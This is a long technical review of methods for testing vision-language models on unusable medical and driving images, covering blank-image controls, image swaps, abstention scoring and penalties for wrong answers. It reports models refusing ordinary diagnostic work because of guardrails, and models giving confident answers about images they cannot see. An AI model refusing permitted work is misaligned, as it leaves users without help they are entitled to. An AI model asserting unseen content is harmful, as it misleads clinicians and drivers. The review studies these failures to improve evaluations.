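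The averages are harder to interpret. A vague prompt like "What is the answer?" may make a model more likely to answer "I don't know", in which case any proper question would raise the probability of both "yes" and "no". The retinal and skin tests used the same question for every image, so PHI can't distinguish one question from another in those tests.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Ovis2.5-2B. They counted a reply as a mirage if the model gave the same answer, in much the same words, with and without the image. On radiology questions from VQA-RAD, mirages were more common where PHI was low (a correlation of −0.36). They suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the question's wording and ignores the image. In the other, the wording doesn't give enough information to determine the answer, and the model behaves as if it had an image, which it has made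 up.

If they are right, rewriting questions to remove clues would prevent only the first kind. But they present the idea as a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it is weak. They point out that GPT-5 mini judged 98% of the radiology questions that produced mirages to need an image. But it judged the same of 99% of the radiology questions that didn't produce mirages, so the need for an image doesn't explain the difference. The conflict with Hao and Floresca may simply come from the different models and definitions.

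Ben-Levi and colleagues also trained simple probes on the internal numbers of two models while an image was present. On the radiology questions, the probes separated mirages from other replies with 72% to 75% accuracy, compared with 59% to 62% for a program given only the text of the replies. The probes are far from perfect, but their results suggest that a model's internal numbers carry some information about whether it is relying on its image.

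### Swapping and covering X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues' audit of eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays shows a basic weakness of testing with blank images. When they replaced every X-ray with random noise, the three VLMs that otherwise used the image either said "no" or gave no answer to every question about a finding. When they did answer, their accuracy was therefore the share of those questions whose correct answer was "no".

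The mix of correct answers in a test set can also inflate a model's score. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% on questions where every patient had the finding, because it nearly always answers "yes". On a set with a more even mix, it scored 46.4%. A blank-image score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how often the model answered "yes" and how often "yes" was the correct answer.

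Lotfinia and colleagues get around this by giving the model another patient's X-ray. One swap uses a patient with the same answer to the question and the other a patient with the opposite answer. They start from the questions that the model got right and count how many answers change:

image use = % changed by the opposite swap − % changed by the same-answer swap

A model that ignores the picture scores 0 regardless of its default answer, and one that reads every picture correctly scores 100. MedGemma 1.5 4B, the model that Hao and Floresca tested, changed 53.5% of its answers after the opposite swap and 23.9% after the same-answer swap, for a score of 29.6. The two larger VLMs that used the image, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 30.9 and 22.7. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question and scored 0.

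MedGemma does use X-rays, but when it was given a new X-ray that should have reversed its correct answers, it kept nearly half of them. Its correct answers on a black image show only that some questions can't be used to tell whether it ignores pictures in general.

The audit also used 452 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. Covering the box in black changed 33.5% of MedGemma's correct answers, while covering an equal area in a corner changed 5.6%. Moving the cover to a similar position elsewhere in the chest, often the mirror image of the box, changed 15.3%. These differences suggest that MedGemma relied partly on the region containing the finding.

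A model can reasonably keep its answer after the box is covered, because evidence of a disease often extends beyond the box. The researchers asked two radiologists to read 100 of these X-rays with the box covered and judge from whatever remained. The radiologists changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers. On the same X-rays, the three VLMs that used the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. Testers can therefore use covering to compare a model with human readers, but they shouldn't expect every answer to change.

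### Choosing and using a blank image

The result of the control depends on what replaces the X-ray. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when Lotfinia and colleagues sent no image, and 86% of them when they sent a photograph of a cat. It declined only 45% when they sent noise. Testing only with a missing image would have greatly overestimated how well the model recognises unusable images.

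*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* compares two kinds of blank, a plain grey image and no image, on 400 medical questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, answered 56.5% correctly with the real image, 43.5% with the grey one and 34.5% with none. A version that other researchers had trained further on medical images and questions scored 58.8%, 46.3% and 54.8%. Removing the image seems to make little difference to the second model, but a grey image lowers its score about as much as it lowers the first model's. Testing with both kinds of blank avoids drawing a conclusion from only one.

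A tester can run the control alongside the main test with little extra work. The model gets each question three more times in the same wording, once with a black image, once with no image, and once with another patient's image for which the correct answer is the opposite. If the model answers by letter, the tester puts the option to decline in several positions. The tester also records every reply, not just the accuracy.

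If a model gives the same answer to a damaged scan and a black one, that answer is poor evidence that the model can read the damaged scan, even if the answer is correct. The tester can keep such questions in the test but should report them separately, because deleting them would bias the remaining set, as it did with MicroVQA. When the two answers differ, a correct answer on the damaged image is more likely to come from the picture, and the swapped image helps to confirm this.

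The control can't replace images that experts have judged unusable. In one option order, MedGemma declined every black retinal photograph but graded 64.8% of the noisy ones at *s\**. A model that flags a blank image may also answer if the user insists, which a later section covers.

In the small test set described earlier, every image comes with the same question about a pleural effusion, so a model will probably give all ten blank images much the same reply, which is its default. If the default is "no", the model will seem to be right on the 20 software-ruined X-rays from patients without an effusion, even if it gets no information from the image. The 20 from patients with an effusion are then the ones to look at, because each "no" is a missed effusion on an image the model should have flagged.

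## Testing driving models on frames they cannot see through

A radiologist with a ruined scan can ask for another while the patient waits, but a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, so it has to react as soon as it loses its view of the road. A driving model should still flag an unusable frame (one image from the car's camera), but the flag only helps if it triggers a safe fallback.

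### What a car should do when it can't see

SAE International's standard J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. It uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Depending on the road and on what still works, the car might pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. At Level 3, the system can alert a person to take over, and that person has to be ready to drive. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

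Stopping on a busy road is dangerous too, so a car shouldn't do it for every smear on a lens. If low sun blinds a camera for half a second, the car can slow down and rely on its other sensors and the frames from just before, but mud on the front lens won't clear by itself. Whether a blocked camera matters also depends on the question, since a car needs its rear camera to change lanes but not to tell whether a pedestrian is standing ahead.

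Conventional systems use separate software to detect a blocked or blinded camera. It looks for lost edges and contrast, which suggest dirt or condensation, and for large areas at maximum brightness, which suggest glare. It can also look for parts of the picture that stay the same while the car moves. A simple version divides the picture into blocks and averages how much each block changes between frames:

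change = (1/*T*) Σₜ |*I*ₜ − *I*ₜ₋₁|

Here *I*ₜ is the brightness of the block in frame *t*, and *T* is the number of frame-to-frame changes. If the wheels are turning and the change stays near zero, something may be stuck to the lens. Clear sky also changes little, so the software needs other evidence, such as a radar signal from a vehicle that is missing from the camera image. The car can then wash the lens, warn the driver or switch off the functions that need the camera.

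These checks detect camera faults, but they may not show whether fog is hiding a particular pedestrian. A VLM that answers questions about the road therefore still has to judge what is visible and respond sensibly if other software reports a fault.

### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests 12 VLMs on driving questions in 17 settings. One setting uses clean images, and another replaces every image with a black one, leaving only the text. The other 15 use software to simulate problems such as darkness, fog, water on the lens, motion blur, failed cameras and transmission errors.

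The questions cover four tasks. Perception questions are about how a nearby object is moving or which objects matter. Prediction questions are about what the car should notice next, planning questions about what it should do, and behaviour questions about its steering and speed.

People also answered some of the multiple-choice questions, which gives a rough check on how much the damage mattered. The table shows results for three-option perception questions, where random guessing would score about 33%.

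| % correct | Clean | Dark | Fog | Some frames lost | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Fog reduced the human score to the level of guessing, while GPT-4o's score rose slightly. The human score covers only 15 of the 200 scenes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the drop in the human score suggests the fog made many questions unanswerable from the picture.

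GPT-4o did just as well on black images, so its steady score doesn't mean that it could see through the fog. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 50% in every setting, apparently by always answering "going ahead". GPT-4o scored only nine points higher than that on clean images, so it had little accuracy to lose.

The wording of the questions also gives clues, because each one identifies an object by its camera and its position in the picture. An object near the middle of the rear view is probably a vehicle following in the same lane, so "going ahead" is a good guess. Xie and colleagues also favoured scenes that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, which may have added more questions that it could answer from the wording.

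A low score on black images is harder to interpret. Phi-3 scored 17.5%, well below random guessing, and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 23.5%. Like Claude Sonnet 4.6 when its medical images were removed, they may have lost marks by declining to answer some questions, so the lowest-scoring models may have behaved most sensibly.

For questions that needed a written answer, another language model graded the replies out of 100:

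| Score out of 100 | Prediction, clean | Prediction, black | Planning, clean | Planning, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 49.1 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 49.4 | 5.6 | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| DriveLM | 44.3 | 4.7 | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| Dolphins | 32.7 | 40.0 | 52.9 | 61.0 |

DriveLM and Dolphins are VLMs fine-tuned on driving data. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o scored about the same on black images as on clean ones, but the prediction scores of Qwen2-VL-72B and DriveLM fell by about 90%. They nevertheless conclude that scores on black and clean images are close across tasks and models. Planning scores fell less, probably because "slow down and keep your distance" is reasonable advice on most roads.

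### When the question names the damage

Xie and colleagues also mentioned the damage in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's multiple-choice accuracy then fell by 3.8 to 14.3 points for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 points on average.

Scores fell partly because models expressed more uncertainty. One model replied that it couldn't determine how an object was moving because of the camera crash. That may be the right answer in a car, but it lowered the model's score. Xie and colleagues conclude that models have some awareness of visual damage but acknowledge it only when the prompt mentions it.

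The models may also have relied on the tester's description of the images instead of judging the images themselves. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the question mentioned that the images had been brightened. If it lost those points by declining to answer, some of its refusals were probably mistaken, because people still answered 80% of the questions about brightened images correctly. Testers could check whether the warning itself causes refusals by adding it to questions about clean images.

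This matters for a car with a blockage detector, because an obvious way to use the detector is to put its warning in the VLM's prompt. A VLM that always follows the warning will repeat the detector's false alarms. The warning might also have no effect on the VLM's answers. Naming the kind of damage in the question changed LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy by at most 2.6 points, whatever the damage.

In a separate test, the researchers asked models to identify the damage. LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly answered 79.8% of the questions about motion blur and zoom blur. But it still answered "going ahead" to driving questions whatever the damage, so recognising blur had no visible effect on its driving answers.

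Models were worse at recognising water or an obstruction on the lens, the kind of fault a blockage detector is meant to find. InternVL2 scored highest, at 50.8%, and GPT-4o scored 29.3%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Damage can also change a model's answer without the model detecting the damage, as when damaged X-rays led models to report more disease. Xie and colleagues found that motion blur tended to make GPT-4o describe the car as driving fast. In their example, the car really was driving fast, so the answer got full marks.

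### How "going straight" hides the failure

DriveBench takes its scenes from DriveLM-nuScenes, a collection of questions about recorded drives. In the original collection, "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of the behaviour questions. A model that always gives this answer is right on all of those and wrong on the rest:

accuracy = 0.786 × 100% + 0.214 × 0% = 78.6%

Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right for every type of answer when the frames are clean. If its cameras go black and it always answers "going straight", its accuracy drops only to 78.6%. It now gets every turn wrong, but the small drop makes it look robust. On a test with four equally common answers, the same failure would lower its accuracy from 90% to 25%.

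Xie and colleagues warn that the imbalance also affects training, because a model trained further on these questions learns to memorise the most common answer. They found a similar problem in BDD-X, another driving dataset, where most actions are "stop" or "going ahead".

DriveBench uses 200 scenes chosen for a more even mix of answers. Some imbalance seems to remain, since LLaVA-1.5-13B could still score 50% on perception questions by always answering "going ahead". Testers can show this imbalance by reporting the score for always giving the most common answer and the accuracy for each type of answer.

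### A grader that can't see the road

Balancing the answers doesn't solve the problem for written replies. DriveBench grades these with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which works from text. It compares the model's reply with a reference answer, using a scoring guide and sometimes a description of the objects in the scene. A reply can therefore earn points for sounding reasonable even if the model saw nothing.

In one example, Xie and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-72B how an object behind the car was moving. Given a clean image, it identified a car and answered "going ahead". Given a black image, it gave the same answer and claimed there were no visible signs of turning or stopping. The grader gave both replies 75 out of 100.

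A model can even score higher with a black image than with a clean one. In one planning example, the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. With the clean image, Qwen2-VL-72B mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign and recommended stopping, which scored 43 points. With a black image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and recommended slowing down or stopping, yet this answer scored 77.

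The scoring guides reward guessing over reporting an unusable image. On multiple-choice perception questions, the correct option earns 50 points, and the explanation can earn up to 50 more for things like describing the object and reasoning clearly. A response that reports a blocked camera gets none of the first 50. It could earn perhaps 30 points for mentioning poor visibility and writing clearly, which is still less than a lucky guess with no useful explanation would earn.

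More information made the grader stricter. In another example, a model recommended slowing down or stopping for a truck, but the reference answer was again to keep the same speed. The grader gave the reply 86 points when given only the scoring guide and the two answers. The score fell to 65 when the researchers added the question and to 60 when they also added a description of the objects. A newer grader might be stricter still, but it would also need a rule that gives credit for a correct quality flag and deducts points for claims about things the model couldn't see.

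When a test rewards only answers, developers have a reason to stop models from flagging unusable images. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that came fourth in a competition on driving questions, some with damaged images. The prompt told the model not to hedge and to avoid words like "maybe" and "likely". It also listed nearby objects, with their types and distances, from the dataset's annotations.

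Yu and colleagues report that the system maintained 96% accuracy under severe damage, which is hard to reconcile with its overall accuracy of 67.4%. Even if the 96% figure is correct, it is a poor measure of how well the model could see, because the prompt included annotations that supplied much of the information missing from the pictures. A moving car would have to get this information from its own sensors.

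### Confidence that doesn't fall with the view

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on four sets of driving questions. The researchers chose models with at most about 10 billion parameters because a car needs quick answers from limited hardware. Software added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

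The researchers did not count quality flags, but they did measure whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. This is useful because a car could trigger its fallback when confidence drops. One of their measures, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence is:

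average confidence = accuracy + calibration error

If the model isn't overconfident in every group, its average confidence is lower than the formula's estimate. The table lists these estimates for NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of questions about objects around the car.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | Estimated confidence, clean | Estimated confidence, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
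| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 69.1% | 67.0% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 59.1% | 58.4% |

Qwen3.5-9B lost nearly a third of its correct answers under glare, but its estimated confidence stayed above 90%. A fallback triggered by a drop in its average confidence would not have activated.

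A car could instead look for individual answers with unusually low confidence. Mammen and colleagues tested this with an uncertainty score that also depends on how much the important parts of the image contributed to the answer. On clean images, the score separated Qwen3.5-9B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67. Glare reduced this to 0.60. It also reduced the AUROC for LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 0.65 to 0.52, close to chance, but raised Alpamayo's from 0.52 to 0.55.

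The damage had much less effect on DrivingVQA, a set of questions from French driving theory tests. No model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points, perhaps because the models could answer many of the questions from knowledge of traffic rules. The AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 for every model and condition, so confidence predicted errors poorly even on clean images.

These results don't show how the models behave on unusable frames specifically. Mammen and colleagues don't describe any check by human drivers, and they placed the blurred patches at random, so the patches may often have missed the object in question. A model could be right to stay confident on those frames.

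The researchers also tried a method that highlights the parts of an image the model attends to. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on DrivingVQA by 6.7 to 7.8 points but made the model's confidence less reliable. The method usually took less than a second, but for one model on one set of questions it added about three seconds, enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel more than 80 metres.

### Tests in real bad weather

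Images damaged by software are only a substitute for images of real fog and snow. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from cars in real rain, sleet, snow and fog. Each scene includes a camera image and pictures made from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The test has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions.

Some of these questions come close to testing recognition by asking whether an object is fully, partly or not visible to a particular sensor. Each label applies to one object and one sensor, rather than marking the whole frame as good or bad. Other questions ask the model to choose a cautious action when visibility is poor, or to judge whether a path is safe.

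| % correct | Is the object visible? | Cautious action | Is the path safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.2 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.5 | 99.5 | 60.3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12.2 | 99.6 | 42.5 |

Yan and colleagues take the high scores for cautious actions as a sign that models can recognise uncertainty. But Qwen3-VL-8B and Alpamayo-1.5 chose the cautious action almost every time while doing very badly on visibility, so they may have just picked the option that sounded safest. Asking the same questions with black images, or with clear frames on which the car should carry on, would help show whether their caution depended on the image.

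Another weakness is that the visibility labels may have given Gemini 3.1 Pro an advantage on the test, because it refined them after two VLMs produced the first versions. People with doctoral-level training in computing or engineering then checked the questions and corrected errors, but they may have accepted plausible labels for borderline objects.

Two other tests from 2026 cover difficult conditions. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (2026) introduces AWDB, a set of 509 dashcam-style clips with human labels for the scene, weather and hazards. A model that correctly reports snow on this test may still fail to recognise that the snow is hiding a car. The Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB) applies 20 kinds of damage to scenes from less orderly roads. Mammen and colleagues describe USB as scoring the quality of a model's decisions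 and reasoning.

### A small test that counts flags

None of the scores above is a detection rate, but a small test could measure one using 60 recorded scenes from a car with cameras on all sides. Half the scenes would have a vehicle or person in the car's lane no more than 30 metres ahead, and the other half would have a vehicle close behind. Lidar recordings would confirm the correct answers.

The tester makes four versions of each scene: one intact, one with light damage to the front view, one with a ruined rear view, and one with a ruined front view. To ruin a view, the tester uses heavy dirt in 20 scenes, glare in 20, and a black image in 20. The side cameras' views may overlap with the front camera's, so three experienced drivers check which questions they can still answer from all the pictures together.

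The model gets two questions about each version, in separate conversations: "Is anything in our lane within 30 metres ahead?" and "Is anything close behind us?" The prompt doesn't mention damage. This gives 60 × 4 × 2 = 480 replies. For the question about the road ahead, the share of replies with a flag would reveal what the model is doing:

| What the model does | Intact | Front lightly damaged | Rear ruined | Front ruined |
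|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always flags | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flags any damage | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flags any damage to the front view | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Judges whether it can see ahead | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For the question about the road behind, the model should flag only the version with the ruined rear view. A model can't get both questions right by always being cautious or by reacting to any damage it detects.

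The tester would also ask what the car should do next and score that reply separately. "Slow down" is a sensible action in many of these scenes, but without a flag it doesn't show that the model detected that the frame was unusable. Flagging the frame and then answering "continue at the same speed" would also be a failure.

Single frames can't show how quickly a model reacts. To measure this, the tester could play a few seconds of video, make the front view unusable partway through, and time how long the model takes to flag it. The video should also include glare that clears after half a second, so that a model that calls for a stop at every brief loss of view doesn't get a perfect score.

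## Scoring flags, abstentions and confidence

The driving test just described produces 480 replies, and some will be hard to classify. A model might answer the question and also mention dirt on the lens, or decline without giving a reason. The tester has to sort the replies before calculating any rates.

### Sorting the replies

Sorting replies in a fixed order helps. The tester first sets aside technical failures, such as server errors and empty replies, and reports their number. Any remaining reply that commits to an answer counts as an answer, even if it also mentions blur. The rest are quality flags, policy refusals or other abstentions, depending on the reason the model gives.

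The meaning of each category depends on the image:

| Reply | Unusable image | Readable image |
|---|---|---|
| Quality flag | Detection | False flag |
| Other abstention | No flag, but no unsupported answer either | Needless abstention |
| Policy refusal | Report separately | Report separately |
| Answer, with or without a warning | Unsupported answer | Right or wrong answer |

An *unsupported answer* is any answer based on an image that experts judged unusable for that question, even if the answer matches the diagnosis. The tester should also record any warning given with an answer, since the warning may lead a doctor to check the image.

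Testers should count false flags separately from wrong diagnoses, which Cheng and colleagues combined.

Some replies fit two categories, such as "I can't interpret medical images, and this one is blurred," which cites both a rule and a flaw in the image. If the reply to the clean version of the image cites the same rule, the tester can count the first reply as a policy refusal. Two people should sort a sample of replies independently and report how far they agree.

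Software can separate attempted answers from abstentions, but the tester has to check its work. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports tests of commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. A small language model sorted the replies into attempts and abstentions, and three other models graded the attempts. Trial runs showed that the sorting step could fail without warning, and that the backup method would then have marked every abstention as a wrong answer. Running the sorter on a few dozen replies that people have already sorted should catch a fault like this.

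### Refusals that have nothing to do with the image

*A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of policy refusals distorting a score. In February 2024, the researchers tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 52 microscope images of tissue. For each question, the model had to choose the most likely diagnosis from a list of ten. GPT-4V often replied that it couldn't interpret the image and that the user should consult a medical professional. When it refused, the researchers sent the same question up to two more times.

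GPT-4V eventually answered 28 of the 52 questions when it had only the image. When the prompt also included a short clinical summary, with details such as the patient's age and symptoms, it answered 47.

The pictures were the same both times, and a pathologist had chosen each one because it showed the features of the disease, so poor image quality can't explain the refusals. Lu and colleagues believe the cause was guardrails that OpenAI had apparently added to stop the model from reading some medical images.

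If a tester had counted these refusals as quality flags, GPT-4V's false flag rate would have been 46% without the summary and 10% with it. If the tester had then ruined all the pictures, GPT-4V could have reached a detection rate of about 46% without the summary just by refusing at the same rate, even if it hadn't recognized the damage.

Counting refusals as wrong answers causes a different problem. Lu and colleagues did this in their main results, where GPT-4V's accuracy was 25% (13 correct answers) without the summary and 63.5% (33) with it. On the questions it answered, its accuracy was 46% (13 of 28) without the summary and 70% (33 of 47) with it. The summary seems to have added 38.5 points on the first measure but only 24 on the second. Neither figure shows exactly how much the summary improved the diagnoses, because GPT-4V answered different sets of questions with and without it. The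 researchers reported both measures, so readers can see how much the refusals mattered.

Resending refused questions also lowers the refusal count. GPT-4V refused 46% of the image-only questions three times in a row, so it must have refused at least 46% on the first attempt. If repeated attempts at a question were independent, the first-attempt rate could have been as high as 77%, since 0.77³ is about 0.46. A doctor would normally see only the first reply. A tester who repeats questions should repeat all of them the same number of times, because repeating only the refusals makes a model look more willing to answer than it is.

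### Detection rate, false flag rate and precision

Once the replies are sorted, the tester can calculate the detection rate, the false flag rate and a third rate, *precision*:

precision = unusable images flagged / all images flagged

Precision is the chance that a flag is correct. It depends on how common unusable images are, as well as on the model.

Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 studies to each of two systems, and 50 (5%) are unusable. System A flags 20% of the unusable studies and 2% of the usable ones. System B flags 80% of the unusable studies and 10% of the usable ones. Both systems answer whatever they don't flag.

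| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable studies flagged | 10 | 40 |
| Unsupported answers | 40 | 10 |
| False flags | 19 | 95 |
| Precision | 34% | 30% |

About two-thirds of the flags from either system are false. Even System A, with its low false flag rate, raises more false flags than correct ones because there are 19 usable studies for every unusable one. The two systems have similar precision, but System A gives four times as many unsupported answers.

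Accuracy in deciding whether to flag or answer would be an even worse guide. System A decides correctly on 94.1% of the studies and System B on 89.5%, but a system that never flagged anything would score 95%.

To choose between the systems, the hospital has to compare the cost of the two kinds of mistake. Switching from System A to System B avoids 30 unsupported answers but adds 76 false flags. If each false flag leads to one needless repeat, System B is better only if an unsupported answer costs more than 76/30, or about 2.5, needless repeats. The general formula is:

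break-even cost = (1 − *u*)(*F*_B − *F*_A) / (*u*(*D*_B − *D*_A))

Here *u* is the share of studies that are unusable, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false flag rate.

System A avoids 10 unsupported answers but causes 19 needless repeats, so the hospital would do better with it than with no flags only if an unsupported answer is more than 1.9 times as harmful as a needless repeat. Repeating every study would be better than using System B only if an unsupported answer were more than about 85 times as harmful.

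Many hospitals would probably accept more than 2.5 needless repeat chest X-rays to avoid one false "no effusion" that could delay treatment. An MRI takes much longer to repeat, and a child who moved during the first scan may move again.

The results also change with the share of unusable images, even if neither system changes:

| Share unusable | Precision, A | Precision, B | Break-even cost in repeats |
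|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 4% | 26.5 |
| 5% | 34% | 30% | 2.5 |
| 12% | 58% | 52% | 1.0 |
| 37.5% | 86% | 83% | 0.2 |

In the studies described earlier, radiologists rated 0.5% of lung artery scans nondiagnostic, and severe motion ruined 12% of children's brain scans. A hospital might therefore prefer System A for the lung scans and System B for the brain scans. Excluding the blanks, the small X-ray test has 60 unusable images and 100 readable ones, so 37.5% are unusable. A model's precision will be much higher on such a test than in most clinics. Testers should report the detection rate and false flag rate, then use them to calculate precision for the share of a hospital's images that are unusable.

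The false flag rate also depends on how many of the readable images are damaged. In the small test, 60 of the 100 readable images have visible damage. A model that wrongly flags 1% of clean images and 15% of damaged but readable ones would have a false flag rate of 9.4%. In a clinic where only one readable image in ten is damaged, the same model's rate would be 2.4%. The tester should therefore report separate rates for clean and damaged images, so that each clinic can calculate the overall rate for its own mix.

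A hundred readable images are also too few to estimate precision reliably. If a model wrongly flags two of them, its true false flag rate could be from about 0.6% to 7%. If 5% of all studies are unusable and the model detects 20% of those, its precision could then be between 13% and 66%.

### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

Some tests combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

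expected score = *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *k*

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0:

*p* − *k* + *kp* > 0

*p*(1 + *k*) > *k*

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Plain accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so *k* and the threshold are both 0, and guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On the 60 unusable X-rays in the small test, half of which come from patients with an effusion, a model that guesses at random would get about 30 right and score about 50%. A model that correctly flags all 60 would score 0%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the guessing model would score about 30 − 90 = −60 points, and the flagging model would still score 0.

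A tester can also choose the confidence threshold first and set the penalty from it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. The preprint mistakenly gives 2, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.

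A penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to discourage guessing on unusable images. As described earlier, MedGemma answered 63.3% of one set of radiology questions correctly with a black image. At that rate, guessing scores better on average than abstaining unless the penalty is more than 0.633/0.367, or about 1.7, times the credit for a correct answer. The simplest solution is to penalize every answer on an image that experts judged unusable, even if the answer is correct.

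Do Rosario and colleagues used a similar rule in their test of document systems. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions, so the right reply was to decline. The researchers deducted 4 points for any answer to these 18 questions, even a correct one, just as they did for wrong answers to the other questions. They asked each question three times, and Google's system answered in 53 of the 54 attempts. It got 33 of those answers right, presumably from what its language model had learned in training.

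The penalties reversed the order of the top two systems. Google's system was more accurate than OpenAI's (96.8% against 94.8%) but averaged fewer points per question (0.793 against 0.862). Without the special rule for the 18 questions, the score gap would have been about 0.02 points, so most of it came from a small part of the test. The score gap narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose system came third on both measures.

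Do Rosario and colleagues wanted to measure how the products normally behave, so they didn't tell the systems about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating it, partly because a model can't adjust to a threshold it hasn't been given. For quality flags, the main test should probably leave the penalty out. Doctors don't usually mention penalties when they ask about an X-ray, and a prompt that offers points for "I don't know" encourages the model to decline. A second run with the penalty stated would show whether the model can become more cautious on request.

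Each penalty also sets only one threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes about training with a fixed penalty. A model that scores best with a penalty of 1 may score badly with a penalty of 9. Testers can avoid favouring one threshold by reporting scores for several penalties.

These scores also treat all wrong answers as equally harmful, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Missing a collapsed lung is far worse than missing a healed rib fracture. A tester could penalize wrong answers about emergencies more heavily, but reporting the most dangerous errors separately is clearer.

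A penalty works as intended only if the model can judge its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and warns that it creates an incentive to abstain without ensuring that the model can recognize when it should. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but behaves as if it were 95% sure. With a penalty of 9, it will keep answering and lose an average of 3 points per question, so the tester also needs to measure confidence.

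### Confidence as images get worse

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, March 2026) measured accuracy and confidence on damaged medical images. Several of the researchers had also worked on MedQ-Bench. The benchmark has 24,894 multiple-choice questions covering seven kinds of medical image and 18 kinds of damage added by software. The team tested 40 models, the newest from late 2025.

Three radiologists set the severity levels by viewing images as each kind of damage gradually increased and marking two points. At the mild level, the features needed for a diagnosis are still intact. At the severe level, diagnosis is difficult but still possible. The clean image serves as a third level.

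| % correct | Clean | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 74.0 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 69.9 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.3 |
| Hulu-Med-14B | 70.0 | 70.2 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.0 | 58.9 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 52.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 45.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Average of all 40 models | 61.5 | 60.4 | 55.7 |

Mild damage had little effect, while severe damage lowered average accuracy by 5.8 points compared with clean images. Gemma-3-27B lost the most, at 8.6 points, and Janus-Pro-7B lost the least, at 3.1. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse, which seems too strong for losses of this size.

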